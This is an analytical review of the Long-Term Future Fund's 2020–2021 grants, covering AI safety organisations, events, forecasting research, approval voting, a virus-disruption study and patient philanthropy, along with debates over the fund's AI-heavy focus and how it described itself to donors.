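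The fund supported CHAI again the next year. Its *May 2021* (2021) payout report lists $48,000 for two engineers already working with the group, Cody Wild and Steven Wang. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, was much more enthusiastic about CHAI than Habryka had been. He warned that a bad engineer can be worse than none, but thought the risk was small because these two worked mostly on their own and had already proved useful.

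Hubinger's evidence for their usefulness came from Gleave, who again did not vote but did contribute to the evaluation. Gleave was one of the few people who had seen the engineers' work, so ignoring that evidence would have been odd, but the fund still relied on a member of CHAI for evidence that CHAI's engineers were worth paying for. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) also reports a $150,000 grant to Nick Hay for alignment research at CHAI, which Hubinger said was probably the grant in that report he was most excited about.

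### AI Impacts and the fair-share rule

Gleave wrote that AI Impacts had influenced his views on how and when advanced AI would develop, and that his collaborators often cited its work. Its recent projects included interviews about why AI might turn out well by default and a study of discontinuous progress, in which a technology suddenly jumps far ahead of its previous trend. If such jumps are common, people may get less warning before AI becomes very powerful.

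He said much of the group's research covered fairly obvious topics that, surprisingly, nobody else had looked into. He partly blamed academia for giving researchers little reason to summarise existing sources or work across disciplines. Bergal took no part in the decision because she worked for AI Impacts as a contractor.

The $75,000 covered about a fifth of the group's budget, implying a total of around $375,000. As they often did for established organisations, the managers set the amount by paying a "fair share" based on how much of the funding in the area came from the LTFF. If the fund provides a fifth of the money available to groups of this kind, for example, it offers each good one about a fifth of its budget and leaves the rest to other donors.

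Gleave also thought that further money for AI Impacts would probably be about as valuable as the first $75,000. This would be a reason to give more if the fund only compared the value of one grant with another, but the fair-share rule is meant to deal with how other donors react. If the LTFF always covered the whole gap, other donors could leave it to pay for everything, and the organisation would be in trouble if the fund stopped its funding. The drawback is that a good organisation may be underfunded when other donors don't pay their shares.

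A fair share is also hard to determine. In 2021 the fund paid a quarter of what the research organisation Rethink Priorities had requested, because Bergal guessed that this was about right. The managers made a more precise arrangement for David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety lab at Cambridge. They gave him $200,000, and another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, agreed that the first $120,000 of anything it decided to give him would go to the LTFF instead. This let Krueger make offers to students without waiting for both funders.

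### Larks's objection to funding large organisations

In December 2020 Larks complained that over a third of the fund's money that year had gone to major organisations. The amount seemed to have risen since 2019, even though the managers had said they would focus on individuals and small projects. Larks accepted that the managers thought these grants were good uses of the money, and that some of the organisations weren't really large. But many donors can judge a large organisation for themselves if it publicly asks for donations, and they give to the LTFF to reach projects they couldn't find on their own. Larks therefore compared the organisation grants to a mild tax on donors who would have chosen different organisations.

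One donor replied that the point was reasonable but they wouldn't feel taxed. They were fine with the managers funding an established organisation if the managers thought it could use the money best, as long as a meaningful fraction still went to projects the donor would never have heard of. The donors who had asked for more grants to established institutions would presumably have agreed.

Larks was counting the whole year, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 80,000 Hours each received $100,000. In the September and November rounds, CHAI and AI Impacts together received about 17 percent of the money. The objection also fits AI Impacts better than CHAI. A commenter on Larks's review counted only four of 17 organisations as publicly requesting donations, including AI Impacts but not CHAI. Someone from another academic centre pointed out that it still welcomed gifts, but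 its donation page was apparently broken and donors had to telephone the university.

Ozzie Gooen, another guest manager in 2021, described a different problem with these grants. Paying a small share of a large budget takes a lot of a manager's time for each dollar granted. He estimated that a $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate, while a $4 million one could take more than 60, even if the applicant wanted only $20,000 from the LTFF. Paying a small share also gives the fund little influence, because an organisation can win a grant with the few projects the fund likes and spend most of its budget on others.

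The managers could save some of this time by talking to other funders. When the Long-Term Future Fund took questions in December, Habryka said that its process worked well for established organisations that other people were already evaluating. Those evaluations make the grants quicker to assess, but this lends some support to Larks's argument, since donors least need the LTFF's help with organisations that several funders have examined. Gleave suggested a separate team, or even a separate fund, for larger grants.

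### Strategy research and the courts

Carlier's $5,000 was mainly for a survey asking leading AI safety and governance researchers which arguments had convinced them to work on existential risk from AI. Bergal thought these researchers strongly influenced what other people worked on, but only a few had written down their views, often imprecisely, and those few might not be typical. Bergal expected many leading researchers to respond because Carlier had already worked with prominent researchers on what the economics of delegation implies for AI risk. By the time Bergal wrote up the grant, she had taken the survey herself and thought it was good. Carlier ran it with Jonas Schuett and Sam Clarke, who received his own grant in November.

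Clarke's $4,455 paid for a move from New Zealand to Cambridge to assist Jess Whittlestone with research on the medium-term effects of AI. In the Long-Term Future Fund's November report, Toner explained that the fund tries not to pay costs that an employer should cover, because employers might then stop covering them. Cambridge University apparently paid moving expenses only for contracts of more than two years, and Clarke's was for one. He and Whittlestone later wrote a paper on AI's long-term impacts. Clarke already had the job, though the grant may have made the move easier.

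Hollman planned to work with an organisation that advised the Indian Supreme Court, first to research the long-term challenges of using AI in courts and eventually to advise on them. The work was an early project of the Legal Priorities Project, a new group doing legal research on protecting future generations. Toner liked the collaboration because people who work with the court could tell Hollman whether the research was useful to them. She called the grant an experiment, partly to find out what kinds of work the new group could support.

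The fund gave the Legal Priorities Project a further $135,000 in 2021 to hire three people. Daniel Eth, the guest manager who wrote up that grant, judged the group mostly by its research agenda, which he called its main output so far. He wasn't fully convinced that academic legal arguments change policy, but thought the idea was plausible enough to try.

### Events and camps

Shi and Victor Veitch held their event at NeurIPS in December 2019, bringing together about 100 people interested in long-term AI safety or in doing high-impact work. Toner called it a very basic form of field-building. The organisers spent most of the money on catering and returned the remaining $1,863, so the event cost the fund about $31 per person.

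Sarma's workshop was about formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software does what its specification says. Wage knew of a small number of AI safety researchers who hoped such proofs could make AI safer, and he thought a $5,000 grant was a cheap way to support them. Sarma had planned to hold the workshop at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, but had to postpone it because of COVID-19.

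The pandemic also delayed the Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning (CaSPAR), a week-long camp on rationality and effective altruism for mathematically talented students. The organisers had taken 12 students in 2019 and wanted 16 in 2020, but they moved the 2020 camp to 2021. The November grant was for the 2022 camp and for admitting graduate students in 2021.

Habryka based his decision on the quality of the staff and on references from people who had worked with them or attended in 2019. He also had a high opinion of SPARC, a similar but longer programme that several promising people had named as the main reason they got involved in work on the long-term future. His biggest doubt was about CaSPAR's size. He thought that about 30 participants was ideal, enough for people to make many connections but few enough for them to trust each other.

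The second CaSPAR grant is one of the harder ones to defend. Habryka acknowledged that no camp had run since the first grant, so he had little new evidence apart from some more positive references. The fund had now committed $58,960 based on one camp with 12 students. Waiting until after the 2021 camp would have given the managers a second camp to judge, though the organisers would have had less time to plan for 2022.

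Neither 2020 report lists AI Safety Camp or AI Safety Support, two other projects that help people enter the field, but the fund supported both in other rounds. Habryka (2019) reported a $29,000 grant to AI Safety Camp in November 2019, the fund's third to the project. In May 2021 the camp received another $85,000, after Habryka surveyed some of its past participants. He still thought the camp offered too little mentoring, but some participants had benefited a lot, and the others considered it at worst slightly less useful than what they would have done instead.

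AI Safety Support was founded only in November 2020, and the May 2021 report does not list it. In July 2021 the fund granted $25,000 for six months' salary for JJ Hepburn, the organisation's co-founder, who gave individual advice to people trying to enter AI safety research. Hubinger wrote that the organisation's future was unclear and that the grant would support Hepburn regardless.

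## Grants outside AI and the dispute over the fund's focus

Five grants, worth up to $179,916 in total, paid for work that was not mainly about AI.

| Grantee | Amount | Write-up by | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Bernard | up to $55,000 | Habryka | Testing how forecasts of an action's effects lose accuracy over time |
| Center for Election Science | $50,000 | Wage | Promoting approval voting in US elections |
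| Nuño Sempere | $41,337 | Wage | Research on forecasting and on when to spend philanthropic money |
| Gavin Taylor | $30,000 | Bergal | Modelling whether pulses of light could destroy viruses |
| Maximilian Negele | $3,579 | Wage | History of how long institutions last |

### Forecasting the effects of an action

A common objection to longtermism is that nobody can predict how an action will affect the distant future. If so, actions should be judged by their short-run effects, however much is at stake later. Bernard, a PhD student at the Paris School of Economics, wanted to find out how quickly predictions become less accurate over longer time horizons.

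The best-known evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that accuracy falls quickly over three to five years. But Tetlock studied forecasts of what the world will look like (states), while Bernard wanted forecasts of the difference an action makes (impacts). Suppose a charity gives cash to poor families, and a forecaster correctly predicts that 70 percent of their children will be in school ten years later. The forecaster could still be wrong to credit the cash, because just as many children might have gone to school without it.

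Randomised trials of cash transfers measure impacts directly, since the people who don't get the cash show what would have happened without it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's November report, Habryka wrote that how well people can forecast the long term is an important question for anyone trying to improve the distant future. He wasn't sure trials were the best way to study it, and thought Bernard might not find much evidence. Good references from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, helped persuade him to support the grant, as did an earlier talk and paper by Bernard.

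Bernard avoided a ten-year wait by using seven trials that were already running. Participants saw only early results, typically from about two years in, and predicted the five- to ten-year results that researchers were about to collect. Predicting a year-ten result from year-two data is roughly an eight-year forecast, but Bernard could check it within months.

According to Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, LTFF money supported the parts of the project that compared academics with members of the public, and Bernard raised $3,000 separately to add people with strong forecasting records. He had been 75 percent sure of recruiting 30 forecasters if he got the money. He spent only $1,100, enough for about 11 people at the planned $100 each, and admitted that he had been significantly overconfident.

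The study became a chapter of Bernard's thesis, which he defended in September 2023, and then a preprint, *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024). It drew on 511 participants and 25,980 forecasts. Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than the public. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics on the main measure, which accounts for the whole range of outcomes a person considers likely, but not when Bernard compared only their central guesses, so their advantage was in judging how uncertain to be. Every group was overconfident. The comparison between forecasters and academics is the study's most novel result, and it depends on the part the LTFF did not fund.

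Less encouragingly, neither academics nor experienced forecasters consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Giving participants advice on good forecasting, or more detail about the trial or its location, didn't help either. Their task was easier than the one longtermists face, because they were looking ahead by less than a decade and had early results from the same trial, which somebody trying to help people in the year 2200 doesn't have.

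Later work by other economists is a little more encouraging. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) examined 100 forecasting projects and found that people overestimate treatment effects, but that the average forecast is still quite a good guide to the real effect. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, much as Bernard's results would suggest.

Bernard took up the question of time more directly after joining Rethink Priorities. The organization's *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* used statistical predictions, instead of people's judgements, to estimate how uncertainty grows over 1 to 20 years in development trials. This matters because noisier predictions should get less weight. Suppose someone starts out expecting an action to have no effect, then sees a prediction that it will do 10 units of good in the short run. If the prediction's error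 variance equals the variance of their initial belief, they should give it a weight of one half and expect 5 units. A long-run prediction of 30 units with nine times that error variance should get a weight of one tenth, so they should expect 3 units. The long-run action therefore has a lower expected value, even though its predicted benefit is three times as large.

### Approval voting

The Center for Election Science (CES) campaigns for approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most votes wins. The main attraction of approval voting is that it reduces vote splitting. Imagine 100 voters, 60 of whom would be happy with either Ann or Ben and dislike Cole. If each person has one vote, Ann might get 32, Ben 28 and Cole 40, so Cole wins against the wishes of the majority. Under approval voting, suppose 25 of Ann's supporters also vote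 for Ben, and 22 of Ben's also vote for Ann. Ann then wins with 54 votes, to Ben's 53 and Cole's 40. But the method only helps if people use their extra votes, because Cole still wins if everyone votes only for their favourite.

Wage wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's September report that experts on voting widely consider approval voting a significant improvement and that it might lead to better government decisions. CES was young but had already won a ballot initiative in Fargo, North Dakota, a city of about 120,000 people. It was trying to do the same in St. Louis, and planned to try bigger cities next and eventually states.

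Wage's write-up doesn't explain how better city elections would change the long-term future, and the managers disagreed about this. When the fund took questions in December 2020, one manager said that CES could have used much more money. The fund held back mainly because of doubt about whether general improvements in government do as much for the long term as more targeted work. Asked what he would do with $1 billion, Gleave said he would feel reasonably good about giving CES $10 million to $20 million of it. He put CES among the projects that were ready to use money and very likely to do some good, even if they wouldn't normally excite him.

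St. Louis voters passed the measure, Proposition D, in November 2020. It introduced approval voting in the city's primaries, with the top two candidates advancing to the general election. The $50,000 grant to CES was unrestricted and came only two months before the vote, so the result is weak evidence of what the money achieved. In April 2025, North Dakota enacted House Bill 1297, which banned approval voting statewide, including in Fargo. The ban was a serious problem for a strategy of winning cities first and states later, because a hostile state legislature can end the reform in every city at once.

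### Light against viruses

Taylor's project was the only one of the five aimed directly at a particular catastrophe. Objects vibrate most strongly at certain frequencies, and some researchers hoped to destroy viruses by making them vibrate with tuned pulses of light. Taylor planned a computational study of whether this was feasible. At best, it would identify viruses that were vulnerable in theory, and other researchers could then run experiments and eventually build equipment. The technique appealed to the fund because it might adapt quickly to a new virus.

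The colleagues Bergal consulted thought the approach was plausible and could meaningfully affect future pandemics. She also noted that other groups had recently started working on it, which makes any one project less necessary. She was most unsure how to compare a fairly narrow project against pandemics with everything else the fund might support. She decided to fund the project, but wrote that she still had no good way to think about the question.

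### Spending now or later

Sempere and Negele both planned to work with Phil Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute who studied patient philanthropy. Patient philanthropy is the idea that donors who care about the future might do more good by investing their money and giving it away much later.

The argument for waiting depends heavily on whether the money lasts. At a real return of 5 percent a year, $1 grows to about $131 in a century. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the foundation collapses or someone diverts its money, the expected amount falls to about $48. At 3 percent it is about $6, and at 5 percent it is less than the original dollar. Negele's project, the smallest of the 23 grants at $3,579, was to find out how long universities, philanthropic foundations and Catholic orders had lasted, and why they decayed, so that researchers could estimate this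 risk from evidence. The risk is hard to measure because institutions that failed early are the least likely to have left good records.

Sempere's year of independent research extended a model he had begun as a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. The model was meant to find the best balance over time among the ways a social movement can use its money and people. The movement can spend its money on direct work, invest it or use it to recruit, and its members can do the work, earn money for it or recruit others. Sempere also planned to work on forecasting with Ozzie Gooen, but Wage was most optimistic about the model. Trammell was one of Sempere's main referees as well as his prospective collaborator, so Wage's confidence in both grants owed a lot to one economist. Sempere later evaluated some of the fund's earlier grantees and co-founded Samotsvety, a forecasting team.

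During the December session, a reader asked whether the managers thought they were living at an unusually influential time, since most of their grants seemed to assume it. One manager found the arguments for this compelling. Another thought the century would probably be very influential, but wanted some research on the possibility that it wouldn't be, and pointed out that the balance between spending, investing and recruiting also matters over the next few years. The fund was not saving donations to give later, and Gleave thought there was a strong case for granting everything it received except a small buffer, because new donations kept arriving.

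### How much of the money went to AI

Many donors did not know what the fund supported. Some respondents to the 2020 survey were surprised by the number of AI grants, and Gleave said that numerous donors were disappointed that the fund did not support work on climate change. He considered unclear messaging the fund's biggest mistake.

Part of the problem was that EA Funds' donation page had suggested a default split between its funds, so people could give to the LTFF without deliberately choosing it. EA Funds changed the page so that donors had to select each fund themselves. It also added a climate fund run by the charitable organisation Founders Pledge, and Vollmer emailed the donors who had complained to suggest they switch to it. The LTFF's managers had no plans to fund much climate work. Bergal thought climate change was unlikely to threaten humanity's existence and already received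 plenty of attention, though she was open to funding research that might change her mind.

One forum commenter thought the fund's description of itself was still misleading. It began with a sentence about addressing global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics", but readers had to go about 1,500 words further to learn that the grants so far had prioritised AI and would probably continue to. Vollmer replied that the opening was quite explicit and linked to a spreadsheet of all the grants. The commenter found from it that AI had received over half of the money the fund had ever granted, about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants. Even forecasting had received two and a half times as much as pandemics. Open Philanthropy, which also prioritised both risks, had spent only about $1.50 on AI for every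 dollar on biosecurity. The commenter called it "a bad look to misinform people who are investing money".

The September and November rounds were similar. Excluding the student camps, about 79 percent of the money went to AI safety or strategy if Mrinank Sharma's COVID-19 research counts as support for an AI researcher, and AI received about 22 times as much as Taylor's pandemic project. If Sharma's grant counts as pandemic work instead, AI received about 16 times as much as pandemic work. Larks, using a looser classification, estimated that around two thirds of the fund's 2020 money went to AI, and thought that many of the other grants were sensible.

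Vollmer said few people applied for grants to prevent pandemics. The page had to attract applicants as well as inform donors, he said, and mentioning pandemics less might reduce the number of applicants further. Gleave gave a slightly different account. He said the fund had received a reasonable number of biosecurity applications in recent rounds, though still far fewer than for AI, but had accepted relatively few. Many applicants proposed to raise awareness in general, and he worried about people doing this without knowing their audience. He was about equally excited by further work on biosecurity and on AI, because longtermists had neglected biosecurity more.

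One manager also defended the opening sentence as a statement of aims. If an excellent new biosecurity organisation applied in the next round, it might receive most of the money, which a donor who had read only about past grants would not expect. Many first-time readers of the page would be choosing between the LTFF and the other EA Funds, which supported completely different causes, so the manager suspected that the aims mattered more to most donors than the exact mix of grants.

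This is a fair point about what the managers would have done with the right application, but a weak defence of the page, because donors usually want to know what will probably happen to their money, and the managers expected AI to keep receiving priority. The commenter also asked why, if pandemics were an equal priority, the managers' expertise was so heavily in AI. The two newest managers were both AI specialists. Bergal's difficulty with Taylor's proposal suggests the drawback of this concentration. A committee that has to rely on others' judgement about biology will probably find it harder to recognise a good biosecurity project, and is less likely to know people who could start one.

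The commenter suggested stating plainly in the fund's description that many grants had gone to AI and that the fund welcomed other applications. Another reader proposed renaming it the Global Catastrophic Risk Fund. Vollmer preferred the existing name because some grants, such as those for forecasting and long-lasting institutions, had broader aims than preventing catastrophes. He agreed with many of the commenter's points and said that EA Funds was working on several of them. But almost three years later, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023) still used the phrase about AI and pandemics to introduce the fund.

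### A fund that donors could assess

The other complaint in the survey, that too few grants went to established institutions, led EA Funds to consider a separate fund for donors who wanted grants they could easily understand. The September report suggested that this fund might mainly support organisations already funded by Open Philanthropy. In December, Vollmer said there was significant demand for such a fund, although he thought the LTFF's existing grants were plausibly the best use of longtermist money.

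One forum user who wanted such a fund valued the LTFF's willingness to back strange projects and would have been sad to see it become more cautious for the sake of its image. But they didn't feel comfortable recommending it to friends who agreed with effective altruism but had no connection to the community. They wanted something like GiveWell's list of top charities. GiveWell evaluates global health charities.

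The same user objected that the new fund's grants could simply replace Open Philanthropy's. Suppose Open Philanthropy intends to give an organisation $1 million, and the new fund gives it $200,000. If Open Philanthropy then gives only $800,000, the organisation has gained nothing, and the donors have in effect paid for whatever Open Philanthropy does with the money it saved. It would be easy to pick ten respectable organisations and give each a tenth of the money, but the user thought it could be manipulative to let donors believe they were making the difference. Vollmer suggested explaining this openly to donors. That would deal with the dishonesty, but donors would still have to trust another funder's judgement, which many had hoped to avoid.
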